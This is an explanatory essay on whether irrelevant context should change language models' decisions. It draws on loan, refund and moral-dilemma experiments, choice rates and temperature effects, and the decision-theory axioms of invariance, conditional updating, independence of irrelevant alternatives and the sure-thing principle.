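# Should irrelevant context change a language model's decisions? Stability and the norms of rational consistency

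## What it means for a decision to be stable

People now use large language models, which are programs that continue text, to make decisions such as whether to approve a loan or which candidates to interview. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) put Claude Sonnet 4, which Anthropic released in 2025, in the role of a loan officer. Two of the applications differed only in one sentence about the applicant's religious affiliation, and the model rejected one and approved the other. It didn't cite religion in either explanation. It cited the applicant's debt-to-income ratio in both, as an insurmountable concern in the rejection and as a concern outweighed by good credit in the approval.

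A model's *context* is all the text it receives before it decides, including the instructions, the case and any earlier conversation. Some of that text gives *reasons*, which are facts that count for or against an option. In a loan decision, an applicant's debts are a reason to hesitate, but her religion is not. *Irrelevant context* is text that gives no reason to change the decision, because it doesn't alter the options, the probabilities that matter or the value of the outcomes. A model's decision is *stable* if it stays the same when only irrelevant context changes.

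The loan pair may show instability under that definition, but two answers are not enough to tell, because the model might have given different answers to the same application even without the extra sentence.

### Decisions as choice rates

A language model processes text as tokens, each a word or part of a word. Given a context, it computes a probability for every token that could come next. Software then picks one token at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. ChatGPT can give different answers to the same question because of this random pick, as the AI company Thinking Machines explains in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*.

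If the model has to answer in one token, the probability of "approve" is simply the number it computes for that token. If it writes out some reasoning first, randomness enters at every step, and an early remark about debt can lead to a different ending than an early remark about income. The probability of approval is then a sum over all the ways the reasoning could have gone. Nobody can calculate that sum directly, but anyone can estimate it by running the same context many times and counting approvals. The resulting proportion is the *choice rate*, and it is the most useful thing to mean by a model's "decision". Haase, Gonnermann-Müller and colleagues (2026), in *Within-Model vs Between-Prompt Variability in Large Language Models for Creative Tasks*, use the phrase "sampling fallacy" for the habit of taking one answer as representative. They gave 12 models 10 versions of a request for uses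 of a plastic bottle, 100 times each. Differences between repeated runs of the same model on the same prompt made up about 11% of the variance in how original the ideas were and 34% of the variance in how many there were. (Bottles leave more room for variety than a yes or no, so these shares should not carry over to loans.)

Suppose a model approves an application in 90 of 100 runs, but in only 40 of 100 once someone adds an irrelevant detail. The variation within each set of 100 runs is *sampling variation*, because the context is the same and only the random picks differ. The drop from 90 to 40 is a context effect. Chance is not a plausible explanation for the drop. If the detail made no difference, two sets of 100 runs would differ by more than 14 points less than 5% of the time.

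If someone runs each version just once and the true approval rates are 90% and 40%, there is a 42% chance that the two answers agree and the context effect goes unnoticed. A model with no context effect, which approves 60% of the time with or without the detail, would still give different answers in 48% of such pairs, so a single flip is weak evidence of instability.

In the loan case, Arcuschin and colleagues collected one answer per version, so the flip in that particular pair could be luck. If the religious sentence made no difference, flips towards approval should be about as common as flips towards rejection across all 2,500 applications. But the model approved applicants from minority religions 3.7 percentage points more often, and chance would produce an imbalance like that about once in a million tries. So the effect is real, but on average it is much smaller than the striking pair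 suggests.

An average effect can hide instability. If an irrelevant detail raises one applicant's approval rate by 30 points and lowers another's by 30, the average effect is zero, though neither decision was stable. *The Illusion of Robustness* (Zhang, Koyejo and Yang, 2026) therefore measures the effect on each question separately. It compares 20 answers given without irrelevant text to 20 given with it, and takes the absolute difference between the two rates of correct answers. Chance inflates this measure. A model that is right half the time, with or without the irrelevant text, would still show an average gap of about 12 points between two sets of 20 answers. The paper estimates the gap due to chance by resampling the answers given without irrelevant text, and subtracts it.

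A decision is stable across two contexts *c* and *c′* that differ only in irrelevant text if P(*a* | *c*) = P(*a* | *c′*) for every option *a*, where P(*a* | *c*) is the probability of choosing *a* given *c*. A model that approves an applicant in 60% of runs under both contexts is stable in this sense, although chance determines whether the applicant is approved in any given run. That randomness may well be objectionable, but it is a separate problem from instability.

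Randomness is also easier to fix. Operators can lower the temperature, a setting that controls how random the model's picks are; at zero, the model always takes the most probable token. (Identical requests can still get different answers at zero, because services process many users' requests together, the size of the batch affects the order in which the hardware adds numbers, and rounding makes the result depend slightly on that order.) But a low temperature does not remove context effects, and it can enlarge them. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (Feng, Meng and colleagues, 2026) describes two judges, meaning models that pick the better of two candidate answers, which each choose candidate A half the time overall. One has a 50% chance of picking A under every prompt. The other's choice depends on the prompt's wording, and it always picks A under half the prompts and always picks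 B under the rest.

Lowering the temperature moves a model from the first pattern towards the second. Suppose that at temperature 1, one wording gives A a 60% chance and another gives it 40% (invented numbers again). Temperature divides the logarithm of the odds, so at 0.2 the odds of 1.5 to 1 become 1.5⁵, or about 7.6 to 1, and the two chances become 88% and 12%. At zero they are 100% and 0%. Feng and colleagues observed the same effect in Qwen3.6-27B, an open model. Between temperature 1 and 0, the chance that two identical calls disagreed fell from 35% to under 1%, which would look like an improvement to someone who checked only whether the model repeated itself, but their measure of dependence on the prompt rose nearly fivefold.

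### Five kinds of change

"The answer changed" can describe quite different events, depending on what changed in the context.

| Change | Example | Does stability require the same decision? |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Identical prompt asked again | The same loan application goes in twice | It requires only the same choice rate; single answers may differ |
| Equivalent rewording | "Earns $48,000 a year" becomes "has an annual income of $48,000" | Yes |
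| Added text without bearing | "The applicant's favourite colour is green" | Yes |
| Added option | The model may now also refer the case to a colleague | No, though a separate principle may |
| Added text that bears on the case | "The applicant lost her job last week" | No |

Repeating the same prompt shows how often a model's answer varies by chance, which is the baseline for judging the effect of a changed prompt. *Benchmarking decision models against generative large language models on medical multiple-choice questions* (2026) put 1,273 questions to 13 models three times each. The least steady model gave the same answer all three times on 92.3% of questions, and four models did so on every question. If one of those four changes its answer after the prompt changes, the change is hard to attribute to chance, whereas the least steady model would be expected to change some answers even with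 the same prompt.

Steadiness under one kind of change does not guarantee steadiness under another. *LLMs Contain Multitudes* (2026) covers an experiment in which Llama 3.3 70B compared pairs of countries on traits such as beauty and democracy. Rewording the question made a detectable difference in 3 of 30 tests, not far above the one or two that chance would produce. Changing the setting in which the question arose, such as a news item, a school or a vlog, made a detectable difference in 31 of 60. (It is arguable whether the setting is irrelevant to such a question. A vlogger and a teacher may want different things from the answer.)

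The central case for stability is added text that has no bearing on the decision, and a single sentence of it can have a large effect. In *JevOut*, Xu, Song and colleagues (2026) studied models that return a probability for each option on a fixed list. On a question about the definition of a term in climate ethics, one of them, Jev, gave the correct option a probability of 0.97. After the researchers added a sentence about a related issue concerning future generations that did not change the definition, Jev gave a wrong option 0.54. Sampling variation does not explain the change, since in the medical benchmark the probability Jev gave its selected answer moved by only about 1.5 points on average between identical runs. However, Xu and colleagues had searched for a sentence that would mislead the model, so the example shows that such sentences exist but provides little evidence of how often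 they occur by accident.

Irrelevant context can change a model's decisions even when nobody has searched for text that would do so. *Language Models Give Group-Linked Fields the Wrong Weight* (2026) sampled each prompt 20 times and found that a field carrying no information still moved DeepSeek V4.1 Flash's choices by 16.7 points. A consistent direction also helps distinguish context effects from noise. In *When Irrelevant Text Matters* (2026), which studies models that answer questions about images, text unrelated to the image lowered the share of "yes" answers in most settings, whereas random errors would not favor one answer so regularly.

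Stability does not cover added options, because they change what the decision-maker can do. It is still odd for a model to approve a loan when it can only approve or reject, but reject the same loan when it can also refer the case to a colleague. This reversal violates the independence of irrelevant alternatives, one of the axioms of rational choice.

Relevant text should be able to change a decision. A model deciding on a loan, for example, should take the lost job into account. The difficulty is telling which text is relevant. In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions* (Yao, Yang and colleagues, 2026), DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided whether to refund a computer game. The customer had bought it nine days earlier and played for three hours, one hour past the limit for a guaranteed refund, and complained that an update had removed the online mode advertised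 on the store page. The policy left such requests to discretion. With no past cases in the context, the model approved the refund in one of six runs. With three similar past cases recorded as denied, it approved in none. When the researchers changed only those three decisions to "approve", it approved in all six.

The swing from zero approvals to six is a failure of stability only if the old records were irrelevant, and the number of approvals can't show whether they were. The request and the written policy never changed, and the instructions told the model to decide by applying the written criteria to the facts. That suggests the old records should have made little difference. But a refund desk also has some reason to treat like cases alike, and where the policy leaves room for discretion, earlier decisions are evidence of how the desk uses it.

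### Consistency, coherence and reasons

A stable model need not have the stronger property of *consistency across situations*, which means keeping the same attitude, such as the same caution about risk, in situations that really differ. For example, a model that is cautious with a family's savings and bold with a venture fund's money lacks this consistency. It may still be stable, because the differences in who owns the money, what is at stake and what a loss would mean are relevant to the decision. People disagree about whether consistency across situations is desirable, since a good financial adviser might also vary her caution with the client. *Benchmarking AI Risk Behaviors* (Mikaelson, Adragna and colleagues, 2026) measures both properties and treats stability as the more generally desirable one.

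Stability is also different from correctness. A model that rejects every loan application is completely stable. *When Stability Fails* (2026) tested three chatbots on selecting genes from experimental data, and in the repeated-run test the selections overlapped completely. The paper measured agreement with a reference selection separately, because a model can repeat the same wrong list every time.

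Philosophers draw this distinction more generally, between being coherent and responding correctly to reasons. *Structural Rationality*, by Kiesewetter and Worsnip, gives the example of someone who believes that he is a great cook, that great cooks never overcook eggs, and that he has overcooked the eggs. These beliefs cannot all be true, so we can see that something is wrong without knowing anything about his cooking. A *coherence norm* requires beliefs, preferences or choices to fit together, whatever their content. Someone who believes without evidence that he is a great cook, and believes nothing that conflicts with this, is coherent but still unreasonable, because he has not responded correctly to reasons.

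Suppose a model approves a loan when the prompt includes the sentence about religion and rejects it when the sentence is removed. Both complaints apply. The coherence complaint is that the two verdicts are inconsistent, whichever of them is correct. The complaint about reasons is that the sentence changed the verdict without being a reason for it, which can be a fault in a single verdict even if nobody ever runs the other version.

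Philosophers disagree about whether coherence matters in its own right. The *Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews* article on Worsnip's *Fitting Things Together* traces the dispute to the question of why anyone should care about coherence, which John Broome and Niko Kolodny found hard to answer. Kolodny, Kiesewetter and Errol Lord came to think coherence matters only as a by-product of responding correctly to reasons. Worsnip holds that coherence is a real form of rationality that does not reduce to this, and *Which Reasons?*, by Fogal and Worsnip, also defends a deep distinction between the two. When the reasons for and against a borderline loan are evenly balanced, approving one version and rejecting the other may involve no mistake if coherence is only a by-product, but could still be a fault if coherence matters in its own right.

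One argument that a model should be stable is that the same reasons call for the same decision. Another derives stability from the axioms of rational choice, especially the principle that preferences should not depend on how someone describes the same options. Critics answer that seemingly irrelevant words often carry information, that values can conflict or fail to settle the question and so leave no single right decision, and that it is better to judge decisions by whether they fit the situation than by whether they stay the same. Others hold that norms of rationality do not apply to language models.

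## The case for stability: the same reasons, the same decision

If a lender approves one application and rejects another, there should be a difference between them that counts for or against lending. Otherwise, approval could not be right in the first case and wrong in the second. The main argument for stability applies this reasoning to a single case that a model decides twice, with and without an extra sentence.

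1. What the model should decide depends only on the reasons for and against its options.
2. Irrelevant context leaves those reasons as they were.
3. So irrelevant context leaves what the model should decide as it was.
4. So if the reasons favour one option, and the decision flips when only irrelevant context changes, at least one of the two decisions is wrong, and a decision that is right is right by luck.

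The correct answer in step 4 is lucky because it depends on whether an irrelevant sentence is present. If that sentence were added or removed, the model would decide wrongly, even though the reasons bearing on the decision would be the same. A doctor who prescribes the right drug because of the patient's surname is lucky in the same way.

Premise 1 is hard to reject, because denying it means accepting that two cases can be alike in everything that counts and still call for different decisions. Premise 2 is true by definition, so the argument cannot establish that any particular sentence is irrelevant, which is what most real disputes are about. Step 4 also leaves a gap, because when the reasons are evenly balanced, or rank neither option above the other, either decision may be acceptable and a flip need not be a mistake.

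The same argument applies to choice rates. Suppose a model approves an application in 90% of runs, but in only 40% once someone adds an irrelevant detail. If approval is correct, the model is wrong in 10% of runs without the detail and 60% with it. If rejection is correct, it is wrong in 90% without the detail and 40% with it. With two options, the error rates differ by as much as the choice rates, so the larger error rate is at least as big as that difference. A 50-point difference therefore means the model is wrong at least half the time in one of the two contexts, whichever decision is correct.

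### Irrelevance and expected utility

Decision theory has a more exact way of saying what makes text irrelevant. A decision-maker often doesn't know which of several *states* the world is in, such as whether a patient is ill. The *expected utility* of an option is the value it would have in each state, weighted by the probability of that state and added up over all the states:

EU(*a* | *c*) = Σₛ P(*s* | *c*) × U(*a*, *s*)

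U(*a*, *s*) is the value of choosing option *a* when the state is *s*, and P(*s* | *c*) is the probability of that state given the context *c*. (In the definition of stability, P was instead the probability that the model picks a given option.) The best option has the highest total value across states, with each value weighted by the probability of its state.

When added text changes the context from *c* to *c′*, the options and values may stay the same, with P(*s* | *c′*) = P(*s* | *c*) for every state *s*. In that case every term in the sum stays the same, and so do the totals and their ranking. A more cautious rule that gave extra weight to the worst outcomes would also rank the options as it did before, because it would use the same options, probabilities and values. So this step does not depend on the axioms that support expected utility in particular.

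These probabilities must be the ones that the information in the context supports, not the model's own estimates. Suppose a model reads that a loan applicant's favourite colour is green, becomes convinced that she will default, and rejects her. If the model's own estimate set the standard, the colour would be relevant and the rejection would be correct. Any model would then count as stable as long as its beliefs changed along with its decisions.

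Suppose, for example, that treating a patient gains 40 units of utility if she is ill and loses 10 if she is not, while not treating her has a utility of zero. If *p* is the probability that she is ill, the expected utility of treatment is 40*p* − 10(1 − *p*), or 50*p* − 10. The doctor should treat her if this is above zero, which it is when *p* is above 0.2.

Suppose her record supports a probability of 0.30, which gives treatment an expected utility of 5. A note that she prefers morning appointments changes neither number. Then the doctor learns that one mild symptom has eased, and the probability falls to 0.26. That is real evidence, and the doctor should take it into account, but treatment still has an expected utility of 3, so the decision should stay the same.

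Suppose instead that a rapid test comes back negative, and that this test misses 37% of ill patients and correctly clears 90% of healthy ones. Among 1,000 patients like her, 300 are ill, and 111 of those test negative. Of the 700 healthy patients, 630 test negative. So 111 of the 741 negative results, or 15%, belong to ill patients. At a 15% probability of illness, treatment is worth −2.5, so the decision should reverse.

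Stability of decisions is therefore a weaker requirement than stability of beliefs. A model that lowers its estimate from 0.30 to 0.26 and still recommends treatment has acted correctly, and an evaluator who marked it down for the changed number would be penalizing it for using information in the record. Still recommending treatment after the negative test would be an error, because the test is relevant evidence and stability allows decisions to change in response to such evidence.

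A model can meet the weaker demand and still hold a faulty belief, because a stable decision can hide the error. If the note about morning appointments moved a model's estimate from 0.30 to 0.60, the model would recommend treatment both times. Only someone who asked for the probability would notice the error, but the same error would change the decision for a patient closer to the threshold.

In the example, leaving the patient untreated loses 5 units in expectation at a probability of 0.30, half a unit at 0.21, and nothing at 0.20, where the two options tie. If a model's estimates are roughly right, an irrelevant sentence will most easily reverse decisions that are nearly tied, and those reversals lose the least. So counting flips alone can make instability look more harmful than it is.

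### Fairness, prediction and manipulation

Besides producing wrong decisions, instability can be unfair. If two applicants have the same finances and a model approves only one of them because of her religion, the other has a complaint whether or not approval was correct. The philosopher Seth Lazar's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?* treats wrongful bias as a failure of "robustness", meaning giving the same output when a morally irrelevant feature of the input changes.

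When the reasons for and against a decision are evenly balanced, the argument from reasons doesn't settle what a model should do, but fairness can still limit how it chooses. If a model approved borderline applicants of one religion and rejected those of another, no single decision would go against the reasons, but the rejected applicants would still have been wronged. Tossing a coin for each applicant would be fairer. It would also fit the definition of stability in terms of choice rates, because every applicant would have the same chance of approval.

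But the argument from fairness covers only some decisions. It doesn't apply to a model that picks a different font when the prompt mentions the weather, since no one is owed a particular font. Treating like cases alike is also a low standard by itself, because a model that rejects every loan application meets it.

Stability also matters for testing. Before a hospital or a bank uses a model, someone tries it on a sample of cases, and later cases will differ from the sample in many small ways. If those differences can change the model's decisions, the test results may be a poor guide. The UAB Reporter (2026), a news site of the University of Alabama at Birmingham, recounts an example from a February 2026 *Nature* article by Haas and colleagues at Google DeepMind and several universities on how to test the moral abilities of language models. Researchers had found that models sometimes gave opposite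 answers to identical questions, depending on whether they had to choose from a list or write a brief answer. Testers who gave such a model a multiple-choice test would learn little about what it tells people who just ask it a question.

As usually stated, though, this argument is too strong. Testers can still predict an unstable model's average behavior if their test cases resemble the real ones. Suppose a model approves 90% of refund requests that mention the time of day and 40% of those that don't, and that half of real requests mention it. The model is badly unstable, but a tester who draws a random sample of real requests will get an approval rate of about 65%, which is correct. A tester who never mentions the time will wrongly predict 40%.

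Sensitivity to irrelevant context prevents testers from predicting individual decisions from the facts of the case, and from applying a result to a new setting with a different mix of details. Testers can't easily guard against this by listing the details that affect the model's decisions, because people have no reason to think of the time of day when they write a test about refunds.

The last practical argument for stability is that, without it, anyone who writes part of the context could steer the decision. Customers write complaints, sellers write product pages, and job applicants write cover letters. If irrelevant sentences can change a model's decision, any of these people can gain an advantage without changing a relevant fact.

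How easily they could do so depends partly on whether the effects are predictable. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) placed short, mildly emotional stories, such as one about a foul smell or a pleasant picnic, before moral choices. In 687 of the choices, one action was clearly better, such as helping the victim of a hit-and-run rather than ignoring him. The researchers measured the probability that the model gave to the better action in each of these. Unpleasant stories lowered it by more than 30 percentage points on average in Llama 3.2 3B, a small open model.

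Most of that drop had little to do with the mood of the story, because neutral and pleasant stories lowered the figure too. Across the models, unpleasant stories did at most a little over 10 points more damage than neutral ones. But the direction was regular, and a manipulator could use it without any search for the perfect sentence. In a different task, where models judged other people's conduct, the stories had no detectable effect on GPT-4.1, a much larger model from OpenAI. (Both models date from 2025 or earlier.)

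Stability prevents only one kind of manipulation, which is steering a decision with irrelevant details. An applicant who invents a higher salary will still sway a perfectly stable model, because salary is relevant and the model has no way to know that the figure is false. Stability is still worthwhile, because a bank can check a salary and penalise a false one, but it cannot do much about an applicant who mentions a lovely picnic.

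Preventing manipulation also requires much stricter stability than predicting behavior does. If only one irrelevant sentence in 10,000 changed a model's decision, tests would predict its ordinary behavior very well. But someone who could try thousands of sentences would find one that worked, much as Xu and colleagues searched for text that would mislead Jev. Most experiments measure average effects, which are a poor guide to that risk.

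### Right answers for the right reasons

Haas and colleagues base their proposal on a distinction that corresponds closely to the luck in step 4. In UAB Reporter's account, *moral performance* is producing morally appropriate answers, and *moral competence* is producing them on the basis of the morally relevant considerations. A model may have been trained on so many discussions of lying that it can repeat the accepted verdict on any familiar case. That would be good performance, but it wouldn't show what the model will do in a new case. Haas and colleagues therefore regard competence as probably the best evidence that a model will perform reliably at scale, and they want that evidence before anyone relies on a model for tasks such as allocating organ transplants.

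They propose testing a model by changing the details of a moral question, some of them relevant and some not. Lying to one's spouse is usually wrong, but usually fine if the lie protects a surprise party, and the day of the week makes no difference. A competent model should change its verdict for the party but not for the day. A model that condemned every lie would pass a test of stability alone, but it would fail this one because it would not change its verdict for the party. Joshua May, a philosopher and co-author, said in April 2026 that he did not believe current systems had moral competence, though future ones might.

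Most existing tests cannot settle the matter. Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar complain in *Beyond Verdicts* that these tests focus on whether a model's verdicts match human judgments, and a match can come from performance alone. In *Discerning What Matters*, Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2026) tried to examine models' reasoning by asking them to list the morally relevant features of a case, weigh them, explain why each one mattered, reach a conclusion and name any further information that would help.

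Their first experiment used 12 cases from earlier research. In one, a nurse must decide whether to bring in a faster record-keeping system that makes some elderly patients uncomfortable. Six models and members of the public answered the cases, and 590 assessors then compared pairs of answers and judged which was better on each of the five tasks. No model did significantly worse than the human respondents on any task.

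However, as Kilov, Hendy and colleagues (2025) point out in a longer version of the paper, writers of ready-made cases tend to leave out irrelevant details, such as the weather and the furniture, and to use verbs like "steal" and "lie" that make clear what is at stake. A model that picks out the relevant features of such a case may only be picking out everything in it. So the second experiment used 12 new cases, adapted from unpublished stories about everyday life. The researchers removed morally loaded language and included irrelevant information. Professional philosophers answered alongside the public, and 586 new assessors made the comparisons.

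The researchers turned the comparisons into scores with a Bradley–Terry model, a standard method for ranking competitors from pairwise contests. The difference between two scores is the logarithm of the odds that an assessor prefers one competitor to the other. The public's score is set at zero, so a score of 0.33 for a model means odds of about 1.39 to 1, or a 58% chance, that an assessor prefers the model's answer. The table gives the scores for identifying the morally relevant features, with the corresponding chance in brackets.

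| Model | Ready-made cases | New cases with irrelevant details |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-4o | 0.33 (58%) | No significant difference from the public |
| o1 | 0.24 (56%) | No significant difference |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.17 (54%) | −0.14 (47%) |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 0.14 (53%) | −0.35 (41%) |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | No significant difference | −0.21 (45%) |
| Llama 3.3 | No significant difference | No significant difference |

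Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Flash also did significantly worse than the public at weighing the features. No model differed significantly from the public in explaining why the features mattered or in drawing a conclusion from them. The difficulty seems to have been in noticing what mattered, rather than in reasoning about it afterwards. (The philosophers did no better than the public on any of the tasks, which may say something about the cases, or the assessors, or philosophers.)

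These results don't prove that irrelevant details made the models perform worse, because no case appeared both with and without its irrelevant details. The second experiment also had different stories, respondents and assessors, and it removed the moral vocabulary at the same time as it added the irrelevant details. Each experiment had only 12 cases, and Lazar, one of the researchers, has since called the dataset "just too small". The comparison also somewhat favored the humans, because the researchers picked the best of several human answers to each case but used the first answer from each model. All six models date from 2025 or earlier.

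A larger follow-up reached a more positive conclusion. In *A Scalable Approach to Evaluating Moral Sensitivity in LLMs*, Kilov, Yanik Guyot and colleagues (2026) generated 1,000 moral cases and gave each one to eight newer models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, in a clean version and with added noise. The noise was irrelevant details, an unrelated chat history, or one of the emotional stories that Shaw and colleagues had used. This time they compared two versions of the same case, which a test of stability requires.

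The models listed the morally relevant features of each version three times. Another program converted the features into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and measured how closely the features from the noisy version matched those from the clean one, with 1 being a perfect match. The eight models averaged between 0.80 and 0.86, while lists from unrelated cases scored between 0.57 and 0.69. The noise often changed how many features a model listed, but apparently not what they were about.

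The threshold is easy to clear, since it only rules out lists that differ as much as lists from unrelated cases. To check that a model could fail, the researchers tested Qwen2.5 0.5B, a far smaller model from 2024, which scored at or below the average threshold of 0.61 under several kinds of noise. They concede that their measure may be too coarse to detect some real moral shifts, and that a model that produced the same generic list for every case would get a perfect score.

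Identifying the relevant features is also different from making a decision. Lazar separates recognising reasons from being disposed to act on them, and says either can exist without the other. The follow-up measured only recognition. Shaw and colleagues measured choices, but in older and mostly much smaller models, so the two results don't contradict each other. A model could name the injured man as the feature that matters, whether or not it had read a story about a foul smell, and still be less likely to help him after reading the story.

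## What the axioms of rational choice require and what they leave open

The argument from reasons needs someone to settle which facts are reasons, and people often disagree about that. Checking whether a model's choices are coherent seems to avoid this problem. Helzner (2026) points out in *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* that an assessor can compare a model's choices with an answer key or check whether they fit together as some stated standard requires. The second method needs no answer key, which is an advantage with loans or moral dilemmas, where a credible key is hard to produce.

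The usual standards are the axioms of rational choice, the coherence norms that economists and decision theorists place on preferences and beliefs. If these norms ruled out instability, an evaluator could use a model's choices alone to show that it was at fault. Two of them come close to ruling it out. The others don't apply to irrelevant text, although their names can suggest that they do.

### Rewording and added text

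*Invariance* requires that preferences not depend on the description of the options. If *d* and *d′* describe the same decision problem, with the same options leading to the same outcomes with the same probabilities, then invariance requires P(*a* | *d*) = P(*a* | *d′*) for every option *a*, where P is the choice rate, as in the definition of stability. The economist Kenneth Arrow called this principle *extensionality*, because a choice from a set of options should depend on what the set contains, not on its label.

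The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman discuss the best-known violation in *Rational Choice and the Framing of Decisions* (1986). They asked people to imagine that an unusual Asian disease would kill 600 people if nobody acted, and to choose between two programmes. One group of 152 saw the outcomes described as lives saved, and another group of 155 saw them described as deaths.

| Wording | Certain programme | Risky programme |
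| --- | --- | --- |
| Lives saved | 200 people will be saved (72% chose this) | 1/3 chance that 600 are saved, 2/3 chance that nobody is (28%) |
| Deaths | 400 people will die (22%) | 1/3 chance that nobody dies, 2/3 chance that 600 die (78%) |

If 200 of the 600 are saved, 400 die, so the two entries in each column describe the same programme. The share choosing the certain programme fell by 50 percentage points. If the two groups were alike, at least half of these people would have chosen differently under the other wording.

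Both programmes save 200 people on average. Someone who cares only about that average could pick either without making a mistake, so the argument from reasons has no complaint about any single answer. Invariance still forbids the swing, because it applies to choice rates even when the options tie. (The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez rejects invariance itself, on the ground that it can be rational to value one outcome differently under different frames.)

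Tversky and Kahneman thought invariance was so basic that theorists usually build it into their notation for options instead of listing it as an axiom. A theorist who calls an option *x*, for example, assumes that its description doesn't matter.

Added text is a matter for a different norm, *updating by conditional probability*. Someone who learns *e* should give each state *s* the new probability

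P(*s* | *e*) = P(*s*) × P(*e* | *s*) / P(*e*)

Here P(*e* | *s*) is how probable *e* would be if *s* were the true state. If *e* is equally probable in every state, then P(*e* | *s*) equals P(*e*), the two cancel, and no state's probability changes. Suppose that 8% of loan applicants default, and that green is the favorite color of one in ten applicants, both among those who default and among those who repay. Of 1,000 applicants, 80 default, including 8 whose favorite color is green, and 920 repay, including 92 whose favorite color is green. Of the 100 applicants whose favorite color is green, 8 default, which is the same 8% rate as among all applicants.

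The sentence about green also doesn't change the options or the values of the outcomes, so the longer application poses the same decision problem as the shorter one, and invariance requires the same choice in both. Together the two norms yield stability, but neither is enough alone, because a model that updates perfectly could still change its decision when someone rewords the application, and a model that ignores every rewording could still treat a favourite colour as evidence.

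Even together, they work only if the model starts from sensible probabilities. Suppose a model assumes that 20% of people who default like green, but only 10% of people who repay do. When it reads the sentence, it should then raise its estimate of default to about 15%, and it would be following the formula exactly. The formula can't correct the assumption about green, because it takes that assumption as an input.

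### Options, menus and gambles

*Independence of irrelevant alternatives* limits how choices may change when options are added or removed. One version is the economist Amartya Sen's *contraction condition*. Let C(*S*) be the options that a decision-maker is willing to choose from the set *S*. If *x* is in *S*, *S* is part of a larger set *T*, and *x* is in C(*T*), then *x* must be in C(*S*). In other words, a decision-maker who is willing to choose an option from a set must also be willing to choose it from any subset that contains it. Similarly, if the fastest runner in the world is Jamaican, she is also the fastest runner in Jamaica.

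A model breaks this condition if it approves a loan when it can only approve or reject, but rejects the same loan when it can also refer the case to a colleague. If its verdict changes because a sentence about a favourite colour was added, it doesn't break the condition, since its options were to approve or reject both times.

A stricter version, from the psychologist Duncan Luce, applies to choices with some randomness. It requires the ratio P(*x*)/P(*y*) to stay the same whatever else is on the menu. This is sometimes too strict. Suppose a commuter drives half the time and takes a red bus half the time, and the bus company adds a blue bus that is otherwise identical. If she doesn't care about colour, she should keep driving half the time and split the other half between the buses, which changes the ratio of car to red bus from 1:1 to 2:1. To keep the ratio at 1:1 while using the two buses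 equally, she would have to drive only a third of the time, even though the blue bus gives her no reason to drive less.

*Transitivity* requires that if *x* is at least as good as *y*, and *y* is at least as good as *z*, then *x* is at least as good as *z*. Without it, nobody can rank the options from best to worst. But a model can satisfy transitivity and still be swayed by wording. Suppose it prefers option A to option B under one description of A, and B to A under another. If A₁ and A₂ stand for A under the two descriptions, the model ranks A₁ first, then B, then A₂. This ranking is transitive. To find fault with it, we must also assume that A₁ and A₂ are the same option and belong at the same place in the ranking, which is the requirement invariance adds.

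Under Savage's *sure-thing principle*, if two gambles have the same outcome whenever some event doesn't happen, that shared outcome should not affect the choice between them. Formally, let *f*ₑ*h* be the gamble that gives the outcomes of *f* if the event *E* happens and those of *h* if it doesn't. Then, for any *h* and *k*, *f*ₑ*h* is at least as good as *g*ₑ*h* exactly when *f*ₑ*k* is at least as good as *g*ₑ*k*.

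The economist Maurice Allais devised a famous test of this kind of principle, which is easiest to follow with 100 numbered lottery tickets.

| Gamble | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| B | Nothing | $5 million | $1 million |
| C | $1 million | $1 million | Nothing |
| D | Nothing | $5 million | Nothing |

Tickets 12 to 100 pay the same under A as under B, and the same under C as under D. Without them, the choice between A and B is identical to the choice between C and D. By the sure-thing principle, someone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D, but many people prefer A to B and D to C. The irrelevant feature here is a prize that both options share. Adding a sentence about the weather would leave every ticket and prize unchanged, so the principle doesn't restrict how reading it might change someone's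 choice.

Decision theorists also disagree about whether preferring A and D is a mistake. The pattern counts against the independence axiom, a relative of the sure-thing principle, but Helzner notes that Isaac Levi kept the axiom and accounted for the pattern by dropping the assumption that a decision-maker can compare any two options.

That disagreement limits what we can learn from experiments that measure choices against expected utility. Helzner assumes that a decision-maker picks each option with a probability proportional to *e* raised to the power αη, where η is the option's expected utility and α measures how closely choices follow it. At α = 0 choices are random, and as α grows the decision-maker comes to pick the option with the highest expected utility almost every time. Helzner fitted this model to choices by GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, two older language models. A high α would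 show that a language model's choices conform to expected utility, but not that they should. Helzner expressly declines to defend expected utility as the uniquely correct theory.

Instructions can similarly limit what a test shows. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) tests independence by asking a model to choose between two lotteries, mixing the same third lottery into both, and asking again. The researchers told the model to maximise money, so a good score may show mainly that the model can follow that instruction.

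### Irrelevant alternatives and irrelevant information

An irrelevant alternative is an option that the decision-maker could choose but doesn't. It differs from irrelevant information, such as the sentence about green, and a model can be sensitive to one but not the other.

Rajput, Chauhan and Kosaraju (2026), in *Does a Hosted Decision Model Respect Irrelevant Alternatives?*, tested both kinds of change on Jev, the model that returns a probability for each option on a list. They gave it texts to classify, such as customers' questions to a bank, with two possible labels, the right one and its strongest rival. Then they added a third label. Where both original labels had some support, the odds between them typically shifted by a factor of 1.2 to 1.7 after the researchers subtracted the variation between identical runs. That is enough to turn a 50% chance into 55% to 63%. Even adding a news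 topic that received at most 0.1% of the probability had an effect.

When the researchers instead put up to 128 unrelated yes/no questions into the same request, the average probability of the right label moved by less than a tenth of a percentage point. This doesn't make Jev robust to irrelevant information in general, since Xu and colleagues had turned one of its confident right answers into a wrong one by adding a single sentence. Software can probably keep separate questions apart easily, but it can't isolate sentences within one text in the same way.

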